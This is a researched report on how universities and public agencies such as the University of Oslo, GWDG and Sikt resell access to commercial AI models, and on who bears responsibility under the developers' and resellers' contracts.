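# Who is responsible for safety when public institutions resell frontier AI models

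## How public institutions come to resell AI models

Most organisations use large language models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude over the internet and pay for what they use. Some universities, research computing centres and national agencies buy this access and resell it to other public bodies. The University of Oslo sells a chat service to other Norwegian institutions. A computing centre in Göttingen sells access to GPT and Claude to research institutes in Germany, and a Norwegian state agency runs a shared AI platform for schools and universities. Several organisations then stand between the company that trained the model and the person using it. Each has its own contracts and sees only part of what people do with the model.

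### The chain from developer to end user

The chain starts with the developer, the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Requests often reach the model through an intermediary platform, which may be a cloud host or an aggregator. A cloud host is a cloud company that runs or relays a developer's models under its own contract, as with Microsoft Foundry and Amazon Bedrock. An aggregator offers many developers' models through one account and interface. The reselling institution buys access from a developer or a platform and sells it to customer institutions, which give access to their own people. The end user is one of those people, or a program acting for one of them, such as a coding agent.

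Students at Østfold University College in Norway can use OpenAI's models through the University of Oslo. The college's *GPT UiO* instructs them to go to gpt.uio.no, log in through Feide (the shared login of the Norwegian education sector), select the college as their affiliation and accept the terms of use. Oslo's software sends a student's question to Microsoft's Azure cloud, where one of OpenAI's models writes an answer. Oslo shows the answer to the student and keeps the conversation on its own servers. Five parties are involved: OpenAI, Microsoft, Oslo, Østfold and the student.

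Such a service usually runs through a gateway, software that checks users' identity, routes their requests to models, and logs and limits use. The institution runs the gateway or has someone else run it. In *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture*, Huijts and Suilen (2025) describe the one they set up at Fontys ICT, a Dutch university of applied sciences, for a six-month pilot with 300 users. Users log in with their university account. The gateway, a commercial product called Portkey, issues keys to courses and research groups. Each key is a code that identifies the sender and has a spending limit and a list of permitted models. The gateway passes each request to one of several suppliers: Azure for GPT, Anthropic for Claude, and an aggregator called OpenRouter for models that Azure lacks. It records who used which model and what that cost, but not the text. All requests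 reach the suppliers under the university's credentials.

### What counts as resale

A public body resells AI models when it charges other organisations for access to them. Fontys served only its own students and staff, so it was not a reseller. Heidelberg University is not a reseller either. It began giving its employees access to commercial models through an aggregator in July 2026, according to its *Mammouth AI* (2026).

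An institution that charges its own departments for AI models is not reselling them, because the payment stays inside the institution. Washington University in St. Louis runs a gateway that gives its researchers access to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It charges them the providers' own rates and books the cost to a university cost centre. Stanford's gateway serves faculty, staff and students who have an internal account to charge, and bills them per use, according to Stanford University's *AI API Gateway*. If a Stanford researcher misuses a key, Stanford can apply its own rules and has no second institution to notify or bill.

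That changes when Oslo sells to Østfold. The University of Oslo's terms of use let it suspend anyone who breaks them, and users from elsewhere are also covered by the agreements between Oslo and their own institution. Oslo can shut an Østfold user's account, but Østfold would handle any disciplinary case because it is the user's employer or university.

The payment test does not clearly classify every case. RWTH Aachen University runs KI:connect, a web application that gives universities in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia access to generative AI. Nine universities, including Aachen, were using it in January 2026, which gave more than 234,000 students and staff access, according to RWTH Aachen University's *KI:connect.nrw* (2026). The university mentions contracts but no fees. The arrangement is resale if the other universities pay, and a shared service if the state or Aachen does.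 Most of the safety questions are the same either way, since Aachen still runs a service for other universities' students and staff.

### Services that institutions built and then opened to others

The University of Oslo created GPT UiO because staff and students wanted ChatGPT and the university wanted a version that met its privacy rules. Its IT department built a chat website on top of OpenAI's models in Microsoft's cloud and launched it in September 2023. Other universities and non-commercial institutions could order it from the start, with BI Norwegian Business School as pilot partner, according to the University of Oslo's *GPT UiO*. Research Professional News reported in *University of Oslo’s own ChatGPT system bypasses Microsoft* (2023) that the service had 12,000 users by December 2023.

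The University of Oslo's *Tjenesteavtale om GPT.uio.no* (2023) is the standard contract that customer institutions sign with the university's IT department. The customer can choose between two set-ups. In the first, requests run through Oslo's agreement with Microsoft, and the customer pays for the models at Azure's rates on top of a yearly fee. In the second, the customer makes its own Azure agreement, accepts Microsoft's terms and connects that account to Oslo's website. Students see the same page in both cases, but in the second set-up Oslo accepts no responsibility for the customer's use of Azure.

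The name that students see can also change. Østfold's students see "GPT UiO". Students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim use "GPT NTNU", which NTNU developed with Oslo. It runs partly on Oslo's infrastructure, but students have to read the help page to learn that Oslo is involved.

Sikt AI applies the same idea on a national scale. Sikt, the Norwegian state agency that supplies shared IT services to education and research, describes the platform as a common core, with commercial and self-hosted models behind it, on which institutions can build their own assistants. It went into regular operation early in 2025. At the end of that year, 42 organisations used it, half in higher education and half in primary and secondary schooling, according to Sikt's *Årsrapport 2025*. *Secure, ethical, teacher-led*, from GÉANT, the association of Europe's research networks,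 gives a more recent count of 80 institutions and 36,000 active users, who make 18,000 interactions a day. Active users therefore average about one interaction every two days, so many still use it only occasionally.

Sikt sells to organisations, not individuals. About three quarters of its income in 2025 came from its users, and nearly all of that was invoiced to organisations in the sector. Selling the service to schools is harder than building it, because procurement rules require a separate tender in every municipality, which Sikt says slows the service's spread. The arrangement may also extend to Finland. On 9 June 2026, Finland's IT centre for science and education, CSC, signed a memorandum with Sikt under which Finnish schools and universities will test the platform (CSC, 2026). A request from a Finnish classroom could then involve public bodies in two countries before it reaches a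 company.

Customers can switch resellers or use several at once. OsloMet, a university in Oslo, at one point replaced GPT UiO with Sikt's chat, then later brought GPT UiO back as a supplement. It now offers GPT UiO, Sikt AI and Microsoft Copilot, and notes that all three are ChatGPT services. An employee can therefore put the same question to models from the same developer under three different sets of contracts.

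### From a free service to an invoice: GWDG

GWDG is a computing centre in Göttingen whose shareholders are the University of Göttingen and the Max Planck Society. It also operates KISSKI, a federally funded AI service centre. GWDG became a reseller because its budget ran short. In February 2024 it launched Chat AI, which offered OpenAI's models alongside open models. The open models ran on GWDG's own machines, but GWDG had to pay an outside provider for every GPT-4 request. On 24 May 2024 it cut off the OpenAI models for users outside Lower Saxony and the Max Planck institutes. Those users' institutions could restore access by signing a contract, under which GWDG would pass on the costs "with low overhead" (GWDG, *Changes to Chat AI Model Availability*, 2024).

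According to GWDG, it continued to subsidise the commercial models for its members under a fair use policy, while contract customers paid for their own use. The platform therefore resold the models to some users and provided them to others as a membership benefit. In May 2026 GWDG introduced usage limits for every organisation on the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and ElevenLabs. It explained in its *Introduction of usage restrictions for external AI models* (2026) that its AI services were growing from a research project into a core offering.

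Institutions can now reach a commercial model through GWDG in three ways, each of which divides the work differently. One is to use Chat AI, either on GWDG's website or through the institution's own chat window, with GWDG's service layer between the user and the provider. For this access, GWDG asks the institution for a signed service agreement, a data processing contract and the name of its data protection officer, according to its *Institutional Access to AI Services*.

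For programmers who want to use the coding agents Claude Code or OpenAI Codex, GWDG instead provides a key and an address at Microsoft Foundry. Their requests bypass GWDG's own layer and go straight to Microsoft. According to GWDG's *Commercial AI Models via External Cloud Providers*, GWDG then bills the user's employer monthly for actual use, through the procurement office the user has named. GWDG's *Commercial Models* lists current models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.

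Finally, institutes of the two shareholders can order Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's product for large organisations. GWDG writes the offer, collects payment in advance and creates the accounts, and users log in at claude.ai like any other Anthropic customer. GWDG's page on the product is unclear about how their data is protected. GWDG warns users there that it has no data processing agreement for the product and that the contract does not stop Anthropic from training on their input. In the FAQ further down the same page, it states that the product falls under Anthropic's standard data processing agreement and that Anthropic does not currently train on such data. An institute has to read Anthropic's terms itself to find out which protections apply.

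Resellers can also get models through other resellers. KI:connect can use GWDG's models, but an institution that wants the external ones this way needs an extra key from GWDG. A student in Cologne might then use their university's arrangement with Aachen to send a request through Aachen's application, GWDG's service layer and Microsoft's cloud to a model that OpenAI trained.

### Consortia and commercial resellers

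In the United States, Internet2, a membership organisation for research and higher education, negotiates on behalf of universities but does not run the models. Its NET+ programme offers more than 20 cloud services, most of them unrelated to AI, and over 650 institutions subscribe to them. Member universities test a product, review its security and negotiate terms, on which any member can then subscribe. *Internet2 Launches NET+ Portkey AI Gateway Service for Research and Education Community* (Frank, 2025) reports that seven institutions did this for Portkey, the gateway that Fontys also uses. A gateway does not include models, so a subscribing university still needs an agreement with a model supplier. NET+ is also adding models. *Internet2 and Google Unveil Leadership Program to Empower Broader AI Access* (Higher Ed Dive, 2025) reports that NET+ added a scheme around Google's Gemini in October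 2025, and *Catching Up on the Cloud* (O’Brien, 2026) announced an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude for Education.

The organisation a university contracts with through NET+ varies by product. According to Internet2's *A Proven Model for Licensing, Governing, and Evolving Instructure Services*, a university buying Canvas, a teaching platform, signs a customer agreement with Internet2, which acts on the vendor's behalf. For Docusign, the electronic signature service, quotes, contracts and bills all come from Carahsoft, a commercial reseller that sells other companies' services to public buyers without running them. Neither product is a language model, but a university that buys AI through the programme also needs to find out which organisation its contract is with.

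Commercial resellers have the same position in sales to US federal agencies. The agency orders from the reseller, which holds the purchasing contract and sends the bill, while the developer or a cloud host runs the model. These resellers are not public bodies, but the comparison is useful because they stand between the agency and the company running the model without handling any of the traffic themselves.

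### Who signs, who pays and whose name appears

The last two rows of the table give the usual pattern, and single orders can depart from it.

| Arrangement | Who signs with whom | Who holds the account for the models | Who pays | Name the end user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT UiO on Oslo's Azure agreement | Customer institution with Oslo; Oslo with Microsoft | Oslo | Customer institution: yearly fee plus usage, both to Oslo | GPT UiO |
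| GPT UiO on the customer's Azure agreement | Customer institution with Oslo and, separately, with Microsoft | Customer institution | Customer institution: yearly fee to Oslo, usage to Microsoft | GPT UiO |
| GWDG, Chat AI with commercial models | Customer institution with GWDG; GWDG with the outside providers | GWDG | Customer institution under its contract; GWDG has subsidised its members | Chat AI, or the institution's own chat window |
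| GWDG, Microsoft Foundry | User's institute with GWDG; GWDG with Microsoft | GWDG, which issues the keys | User's employer, monthly | Claude Code or Codex |
| GWDG, Claude Enterprise | Shareholder's institute with GWDG; GWDG with Anthropic | GWDG, which creates the user accounts | Institute, in advance | Claude |
| Sikt AI | Customer institution with Sikt; Sikt with the model suppliers | Sikt | Customer institution | Sikt AI |
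| Internet2 NET+ | Internet2 with the vendor; member with Internet2 or a commercial reseller | Member institution | Member institution | The vendor's product, or the member's own portal |
| US federal sale | Agency with a commercial reseller; reseller with the developer | Agency | Agency, through the reseller | The developer's product |

The account column matters most when something goes wrong, because a supplier that wants to warn or cut off a customer will go to the account holder. In five of the eight rows, the account holder is a reselling institution whose account carries the traffic of many others.

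### Why institutions do it

Public institutions resell AI models partly because of price, though none of these bodies appears to seek a profit. Oslo's standard agreement charges NOK 50,000 a year for up to 10,000 users, or NOK 5 per user for a customer with the full 10,000, before any charge for the models. Huijts and Suilen judged that a ChatGPT Plus subscription for every member of staff would cost Fontys far more than a shared gateway. Joint arrangements also save legal work. In a testimonial in Internet2's *Implement Cloud Services Faster and Reduce Risk*, a contracts director at Carnegie Mellon University credits NET+ with much shorter contract reviews. RWTH Aachen offers KI:connect members ready-made documents on data protection and copyright.

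Institutions also often cite equal access. At Fontys, students who could pay for ChatGPT Plus or Claude Pro outpaced those on free versions, and some teachers paid for subscriptions with their own credit cards and claimed the money back. Sikt extends the argument to institutions, saying that a small college gets the same access as a large university. A platform with many suppliers also lets users choose between models and keeps the institution from depending on one company.

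Privacy was Oslo's main selling point. Conversations stay on the university's own servers, and Microsoft does not learn the user's name. These protections apply only when users reach the model through the reseller's software. GWDG advises against using its Foundry and Claude Enterprise routes, which give users direct access, for sensitive data, partly because US law can oblige American companies to hand data to the authorities.

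Another motive for the University of Oslo was to reduce content filtering, which directly affects safety. When it announced a new version of GPT UiO, the university listed "fewer content filters" among the three improvements that users would notice most. Researchers who study extremism or sexual violence may well need this, but it also means that the university loosened a safeguard between the model and its users, both at Oslo and at the institutions that buy the service from it.

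Some institutions choose not to rely on joint purchasing. Fontys considered buying through SURF, the Dutch counterpart of Sikt, but didn't want to rely on another layer of management between the university and the provider. Huijts and Suilen would still connect SURF's planned AI service to their gateway as one supplier among several.

### Terms that recur in the contracts

A usage policy is the developer's list of forbidden and restricted uses, and it binds people through contract. End users in a resale chain may be bound by several of these policies. The University of Giessen's *Terms of Use* supplement those of GWDG, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and a student there has to comply with all of them. Resellers also write their own lists. Oslo's forbids, among other things, writing malicious code and presenting the model's text as written by a human.

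The developer has no contract with that student, so its rules have to be passed down through the contracts between them. A flow-down is a contract duty that a party must pass on to the next party in the chain. If Microsoft forbids a use and requires Oslo to forbid it too, Oslo has to write the ban into its terms for Østfold and its students. Oslo's agreement makes the customer institution responsible for ensuring that its users follow the terms. If one party leaves the duty out of its contract with the next, everyone further down the chain is free of it, at least under contract law.

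Abuse monitoring is automated or human review of prompts and answers to find forbidden use. The University of Bremen (2025) tells its users that GWDG passes their full prompts to Microsoft but does not have to reveal who they are, and that Microsoft may keep the text for up to 30 days to prevent misuse. Microsoft can therefore read a suspicious prompt without knowing who wrote it.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from claims by outsiders. If a publisher sued Østfold over a text the model had produced, an indemnity from Oslo would require Oslo to pay, but Oslo's standard agreement doesn't include one. A liability cap is the most one party can owe another under a contract. Oslo sets it at one year's fees, which is NOK 55,000 for a college with fewer than 1,000 users and its own Azure agreement.

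## Checking what developers and platforms require of a reseller

A reselling institution depends on contracts it did not write. Before it promises a reliable service to a college in another city, it needs to know whether the developer can cut off its account because one student broke a rule. The first thing to check is whether the contracts permit resale, because the other clauses hardly matter if they don't. The next is what the institution must do to run the service: pass on the usage policy, take responsibility for the account and answer questions about users. The clauses on suspension, indemnity and the liability cap determine what happens when something goes wrong.

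Three contracts show how these clauses work. The first is Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, its ordinary contract for organisations. The second is a modified version of those terms that Carahsoft offered US federal agencies in 2025. The third is OpenAI's services agreement for US government buyers, which the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency, approved on 30 April 2026.

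All three place most duties on the "Customer", so an institution must first work out who that is. In the Carahsoft sale, the customer is the agency, which has its own contract with Anthropic. Under the terms, Carahsoft has no role in supervising how the agency's staff use Claude. A university that buys access in its own name and resells it is itself the customer. It then bears every duty below, even when the person who breaks a rule studies somewhere else.

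The Carahsoft terms predate the 2026 break between Anthropic and the US government, so an agency may no longer be able to order under them. Under clause I.2, Anthropic has no duty to keep serving an agency, or to contract with it directly, once the reseller's agreement with Anthropic ends.

### Permission to resell

Clause D.4 of the ordinary terms forbids customers to resell Claude "except as expressly approved by Anthropic", and the federal version has the same wording. Yet clause A.1 lets customers use Claude to power products and services for their own customers and users. Anthropic does not define the difference between such a product and resale. A chat website with its own login and storage, like GPT UiO, looks like a product, while an API key that gives direct access to the model looks like resale. An institution that charges other bodies should get written approval rather than rely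 on its own reading of the clauses.

OpenAI draws a similar line. A government customer may not resell or lease access to its account, or buy, sell or transfer the keys that programs use to reach the models. It may build an application on those models and open it to end users, including its customers and students. The agreement recognises authorised resellers, but the resale ban has no exception for approved cases, so an institution that wants to sell access alone would need a separate arrangement with the company. OpenAI (2025) used the same ban in its ordinary services agreement.

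GWDG issues keys to programmers at other institutes, which would be hard to defend under OpenAI's direct terms. But the keys give access to Microsoft Foundry, so permission has to come from GWDG's contract with Microsoft. Whether a reseller may offer a service can therefore depend on which supplier it uses.

Anthropic's rules on resale still apply to an institution that buys Claude through a cloud host. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, as well as the end users of products built on Claude. It forbids anyone to resell or proxy Claude "through unauthorized means". A department that built a website to route several institutes' requests through one consumer subscription, such as Claude Pro, would break this rule even if it charged nothing.

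A university that resells Anthropic's service without permission could also lose legal protection. Anthropic defends customers against copyright and similar claims only if they used the service in accordance with the terms. If a third party sues Anthropic over use that violated the resale ban, the customer has to pay for Anthropic's defence and any judgment.

Schools face a tighter limit under Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*. A school may give access to its own employees, and it again needs approval to resell. Regional service agencies, which are public bodies that support many school districts, can also sign these terms under Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026), but signing does not entitle an agency to share the service with the teachers of all its districts.

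### Passing on the usage policy

Clause D.2 of Anthropic's terms allows the customer "and its Users" to use Claude only in compliance with the usage policy, and Anthropic may suspend a customer if a user violates it. Anthropic does not tell customers to copy the policy into their own contracts, but a reseller has a strong reason to bind its users to the policy by contract, because it would otherwise answer to Anthropic for conduct it had never forbidden.

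Anthropic has set a less strict standard for sales through cloud platforms. An earlier version of its terms for Claude on Amazon Bedrock required customers to use "reasonable efforts" to make their users comply. Anthropic (2024) used the same words for Claude on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for models. A reseller that wrote clear rules, informed its users and acted on complaints could argue that it had met this standard even if a student broke the policy, a defence that clause D.2 of the ordinary terms does not provide.

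Some duties require more than a link to the policy. Anthropic requires customers to tell their users that factual claims in the model's answers need independent checking. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also require buyers of the Team and Enterprise products to tell users that the organisation can see and control the data they submit. A reseller without direct contact with users must get the customer institution to give these notices.

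Universities should look closely at the rules for high-risk uses. Under Anthropic's current policy, these include ranking applicants, grading exams that decide graduation, and deciding whether a student cheated. A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it, and the student must be told that AI was involved. Multiple-choice tests are exempt. The reseller's IT staff cannot check any of this because it happens in the customer institution's exam office. Only that institution can carry out the review, so the reseller has to pass the duty on to it and not just to individual users.

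OpenAI forbids customers to let minors use its services without consent from a parent or guardian. A platform that serves schools, like Sikt AI, would need the schools to handle such a requirement.

A developer can also apply its policy by setting requirements for how customers design their services. OpenAI does this for the version of its service that meets FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud products. An agency that builds a chat application on this version must restrict it to certain topics or tie its answers to trusted documents. General-purpose chat is not allowed. Anyone who writes prompts must be internal or log in by an approved method. The agency must also run moderation software and notify OpenAI of notable spikes in severe abuse. A service like GPT UiO could not run under these conditions because its purpose is to offer general chat. However, an agency can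 learn more about what OpenAI expects from these conditions than from a bare instruction to comply with the usage policy.

### Answering for the account and its users

Anthropic's terms (clause D.5) and OpenAI's terms make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. OpenAI specifies that this includes activity by people who reach the models through the customer's own application. A national platform with dozens of institutions behind one account would therefore be responsible to the developer for all their activity, whether a forbidden request came from a pupil or from the platform's own administrator.

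An institution can reduce that exposure by splitting the accounts. When an OpenAI customer's affiliates (organisations under common control with it) want to keep their use separate, OpenAI has them sign their own orders and gives each a separate workspace. The customer remains responsible for affiliates that stay in its workspace. Independent universities are not affiliates of each other, but Oslo's second set-up achieves much the same for them because each customer brings its own Azure agreement. The drawback is that every customer institution then has to read and accept the upstream terms itself, which resale was supposed to make unnecessary.

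Under clause D.2, the customer must also cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information about compliance with the usage policy, "including to verify Customer's identity and use of the Services". The clause mentions only the customer's identity and does not expressly entitle Anthropic to a student's name, but a request about how someone used the service could lead to disclosing it. A reseller that promises to keep users' names from its suppliers should therefore check that every supplier's terms allow this. It needs at least to be able to identify the user internally and investigate, even if it does not share the name.

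Under OpenAI's agreement, a government customer assures the company that none of its end users are in countries under US embargo or on US lists of restricted parties, and it must comply with any "know your customer" rules that apply to them. A reseller cannot honestly give that assurance for thousands of people at other institutions unless those institutions check their own users.

### When one user can end the service for everyone

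Under the ordinary terms, Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that "any User" is violating the usage policy. It must make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the problem is fixed, but it owes nothing for losses during the suspension. To end the contract for a material breach, Anthropic must give 30 days' notice, during which the customer can fix the breach. Either side can also end the contract without giving a reason, though Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. A reseller that has promised its customers a year of service may therefore have a month to find a replacement.

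As written, the federal terms are harsher. Clause I.2 lets Anthropic end or suspend the service immediately upon notice if the agency or any of its users breaches the terms, or if the reseller fails to pay Anthropic. An agency that has paid on time could therefore lose Claude because Carahsoft had not passed the money on. Accountability fails here because the agency would be cut off for a missed payment it did not cause and could not see.

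The termination right applies only as far as federal law allows, including the Contract Disputes Act, which sets the procedure for disputes over federal contracts. Under clause J.1, Anthropic must keep performing the contract during such a dispute and must comply with the decisions of the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the agency. But Anthropic can still suspend access temporarily when it sees a risk to its services. A university in Norway or Germany has no contracting officer to appeal to. If it signs the ordinary terms, its disputes go to an arbitrator in Dublin after 45 days of attempted settlement.

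If an end user causes what OpenAI's agreement calls a security emergency, OpenAI may first ask the customer to suspend that user's account, and may suspend it itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. OpenAI can suspend the whole service if the law requires it or if that is necessary to stop the emergency, but it must try to keep the suspension narrow. The agreement defines a security emergency broadly enough to include any use that could reasonably create a credible risk of harm or a liability for OpenAI or anyone else.

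This approach is better for resale, but it assumes that OpenAI can see individual accounts. When users go through a gateway, OpenAI usually sees only one application, and the users' accounts exist only on the reseller's system. The reseller then has to identify and block the user itself, quickly enough that OpenAI has no reason to cut off the whole application.

### Indemnity, liability caps and policy changes

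The developers' terms differ most in who pays and in how quickly new rules apply.

| Contract | What the customer promises to cover for the developer | Usual limit on what either side owes | When a changed usage policy applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary terms | Outsiders' claims over inputs or forbidden use | Fees the customer paid in the past 12 months | 30 days after posting |
| Anthropic, federal terms through Carahsoft (2025) | The same, except for federal bodies under the Anti-Deficiency Act | Fees the reseller paid Anthropic for that customer's use in the past 12 months | At the next order, or with an extra purchase |
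| Anthropic, US public schools | The same, unless state law forbids it | Fees of the past 12 months, or $100 if that is more | Material changes at renewal or with a new purchase |
| OpenAI, US government (2026) | Nothing, but it gives warranties | What the customer paid OpenAI in the past 12 months | At the next order or renewal; material changes need both signatures |

The customer's indemnity, which the reseller gives Anthropic, is the most dangerous clause for a public reseller. Suppose a student at a customer institution uses Claude to write convincing phishing emails, and a victim sues Anthropic. Under clause K.2 of the ordinary terms, the reseller has to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment, because the use broke the policy and the student was one of the reseller's users. The liability cap does not apply to indemnities. The reseller can recover the money only if its contract with the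 customer institution allows it.

Anthropic exempts US federal agencies from clause K.2 because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids them to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, which an open-ended promise to pay would do. The exemption depends on the buyer's legal status and does not make the conduct any safer. Anthropic must bear losses that an ordinary customer would have to cover, so it has a reason to rely more on suspension when it deals with agencies. Public bodies elsewhere should check before signing whether their own law forbids such promises, as some US states' laws do for schools.

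OpenAI, by contrast, deletes the customer's indemnity for government buyers. Its *Business Terms*, an older contract that it has since replaced, made customers cover claims over forbidden use, their inputs and their applications. A government agency instead warrants that it will not break the agreement and that its applications will not give rise to third-party claims against OpenAI. No agency can be sure of keeping the second promise, but breaking it leads to an ordinary claim for damages, which normally falls under the liability cap.

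The developers, in turn, indemnify customers against intellectual property claims. Neither developer has promised to pay if a model gives a patient harmful advice and the patient sues the hospital that bought the service. Even for copyright, the customer's own software can weaken the protection. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining Claude with technology it did not provide, which includes a reseller's gateway or document search. For customers who build on its models, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend the indemnity to claims over the models' answers. One exclusion depends on what the customer or its end users knew or should have known, so the reseller could lose its protection because of what a student knew.

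The caps are low compared with the harm a model could cause. A reseller that pays Anthropic $20,000 a month could claim up to $240,000 for direct losses after a full year, but only $20,000 if the fault occurs after one month. That sum has to cover the losses of all its customer institutions, and the reseller cannot claim for lost data or lost business. For services still in testing, Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower. A reseller should consider this lower limit carefully before enabling such services for other institutions.

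The government contracts partly exempt serious injury from the limits on liability. Anthropic lifts the limits for federal buyers when its gross negligence or wilful misconduct causes injury or death. OpenAI lifts the cap on the amount even for ordinary negligence, which helps an injured person because gross negligence is much harder to prove. Anthropic's ordinary terms list no such exceptions and apply the limits as far as the law permits.

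An agency's obligations depend partly on when it placed its order. The Carahsoft contract includes Anthropic's usage policy of June 2024, which forbids customers to use Claude to advocate for a political party, issue or position, or to lobby officials. Anthropic's current policy instead targets deception, such as hidden sponsorship and false statements about elections. Under clause M.3, an agency with an existing order keeps the old rules until it buys again, unless a change in the law forces an update. If two public bodies asked Claude to draft the same honest appeal for more school funding, only the one with the older order would be in breach.

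The delay protects agencies from surprise, but it also slows new safeguards. A university on the ordinary terms has only 30 days to learn of a change, rewrite its own rules and inform every customer institution. Anthropic's current policy, for instance, forbids sustained and needless cruelty towards the models, a ban that few resellers are likely to have in their own rules yet.

### Two usage policies on one request

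When a reseller buys Claude on Amazon Bedrock, both Amazon's and Anthropic's rules apply to each request. Amazon can enforce its policy through the cloud contract. Anthropic also requires customers to follow the cloud host's policies as a condition of using Claude there. A user who breaks Amazon's rules therefore puts the reseller in breach of its agreements with both companies, although Anthropic accepts no responsibility for Amazon's platform.

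The company with the right to enforce a rule may not be the one able to notice a breach. Under the earlier Bedrock terms, Amazon sent Anthropic usage data and notices of harmful content, but not the text itself. In its 2024 terms for Vertex AI, Anthropic gave only one example of what it received, the volume of use. Anthropic has since made an exception for some models, which allows it to keep and review their inputs and answers even when they run on a cloud host.

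Anthropic names only Bedrock and Vertex AI as platforms where the cloud company hosts Claude and Anthropic normally has no access to the content. GWDG sells access for Claude Code through Microsoft Foundry, which is not on that list. GWDG's customers therefore cannot rely on that assurance and should ask GWDG or Microsoft who can read their requests.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compares the policies of 30 developers, sorting their rules into 127 categories of forbidden use. Anthropic's policy covered 69 of the categories and OpenAI's covered 46. Amazon's cloud distributed models from seven developers, including Amazon, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six developers' policies on fewer than 60 per cent of the categories. The figures date from April 2024 and several policies have changed since, but anyone who offers many models still has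 to deal with policies that differ.

Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, banned political content in 2024, whereas Amazon and Google did not, according to Klyman. If a user wrote a campaign leaflet with Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic did not receive the text, and Amazon, which ran the platform, had no such ban of its own to enforce. The breach of Anthropic's rule would probably have gone unnoticed unless the reseller checked for it.

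A platform that hosts models from several developers can enforce each developer's policy separately, or apply the strictest rule in each category to every model. Klyman found little evidence that cloud hosts had built the software to enforce developers' policies, and thought the second approach would be difficult because the policies vary so much. A university that offers both GPT and Claude has to make the same choice. A single strict list is easier to explain to students, but it would block some research that one of the developers allows.

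Aggregators add another contract, and their own rules can cover little. Klyman counted seven forbidden categories in the rules of Together, a company that distributes other developers' models as well as its own. An institution that followed only that list would miss most of what Anthropic forbids. The resale ban also applies to aggregators. Before an institution resells access from an aggregator such as OpenRouter, it should ask for proof that each developer has approved the aggregator's resale and that this approval covers a second sale. It should also ask whose account the requests use, because the developer would suspend that account for a violation, possibly one by an unrelated customer.

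### What researchers found in the terms

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compares the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It finds that their restrictions differ widely in strictness and specificity, and that they particularly complicate security research, computational social science and psychology. These are ordinary subjects at a university, so a reseller in this sector will have customers who need to use the models in ways that look like misuse.

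Anthropic now offers verification programmes through which security and life science researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards. Anthropic describes the customer as the applicant, so a security lab at an institution that buys from a reseller may have to apply through the reseller, which would then vouch for work it does not supervise.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood on 6 November 2025. Two people answered 59 questions about each service's terms, and an adjudicator settled the differences. All six companies made users responsible and liable for their inputs and the model's outputs, and none gave any assurance of quality. Every company could suspend or terminate a user's access for violations, but none explained which violations would lead to which penalty. Pandit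 and colleagues argue that making users responsible for outputs is unworkable, because the company controls the model, the hidden instructions and the filters, while the user can only change the prompt.

The study excluded enterprise contracts, and it measures the terms against European consumer law, which a university buying for resale can't normally invoke. But the business terms are similar. Anthropic leaves customers to decide whether an answer suits their purpose, and OpenAI makes government customers solely responsible for all use of the outputs. A reseller has more control than a consumer because it can add filters and limit who gets access, but it has no more influence over how the developer trained the model.

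Organisations get some promises that consumers lack. Besides the copyright indemnity, Anthropic warranted to federal buyers that it had developed its services to operate according to their model cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It also promised that overall security would not materially decrease during the order. The ordinary terms contain neither promise. A large reseller could reasonably ask for both, because they would give it a specific commitment to cite if a model behaved very differently from its published description.

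Pandit and colleagues also found a clause in which Mistral, the French developer of Le Chat, forbade customers to report a "serious incident" to an authority unless the applicable AI laws required it. A reseller that signed such a clause could not voluntarily warn a regulator about a fault it had found.

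## Writing the contract with customer institutions

After accepting its suppliers' terms, a reselling institution has to decide which duties to keep and which to pass on to its customers. The University of Oslo did this for GPT UiO in a standard agreement dated 5 October 2023. The agreement has general terms, a service description, a price list and a final part for any changes an individual customer negotiates.

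Most of the contract would suit any software that one university runs for another. Only one sentence deals directly with how people use the model, and it makes the customer responsible for ensuring that all its users follow the terms of use. No clause covers harmful answers, content filters or a request from Microsoft for information about a user. When the model causes a problem, the two institutions have to work out from general clauses who should deal with it.

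### What Oslo promises

Under clause 1.1, customers get the service "as is", and it may contain errors. Oslo will try to correct them but guarantees no particular uptime unless the parties expressly agree on one. According to the service description, availability is normally 95 per cent, which would allow about 18 days of downtime a year, and depends on Microsoft. The general terms take precedence over the description, so a customer should treat the figure as a target.

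Oslo sells the service without user support. Customers that want a help desk must organise their own, though they can send error reports to Oslo's IT support. This keeps the price low but also affects safety. If a student gets an answer that encourages self-harm, the first person to hear of it probably works at the student's college and has no control over the model's settings. The agreement does not give that person an urgent contact.

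Oslo makes firmer commitments on data security, and they are specific enough for a customer to enforce. It must take industry-standard measures to keep data confidential and protect it from unintended changes, attacks and viruses. It must also keep each customer's data separate from the others' as far as possible.

Customers have little say over changes to the service. Under clause 1.5, Oslo must give notice of a new version within a reasonable time, and the customer must keep up with Oslo's upgrades. The agreement describes a chat service with models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. By the time OsloMet returned to GPT UiO as a customer, users could choose GPT-5, upload files and build their own chatbots, called AI assistants. Uploading files makes it easier to enter personal data by mistake, and an assistant with a badly written instruction can mislead everyone who uses it. The standard terms give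 a customer no right to keep such functions switched off until it has assessed them.

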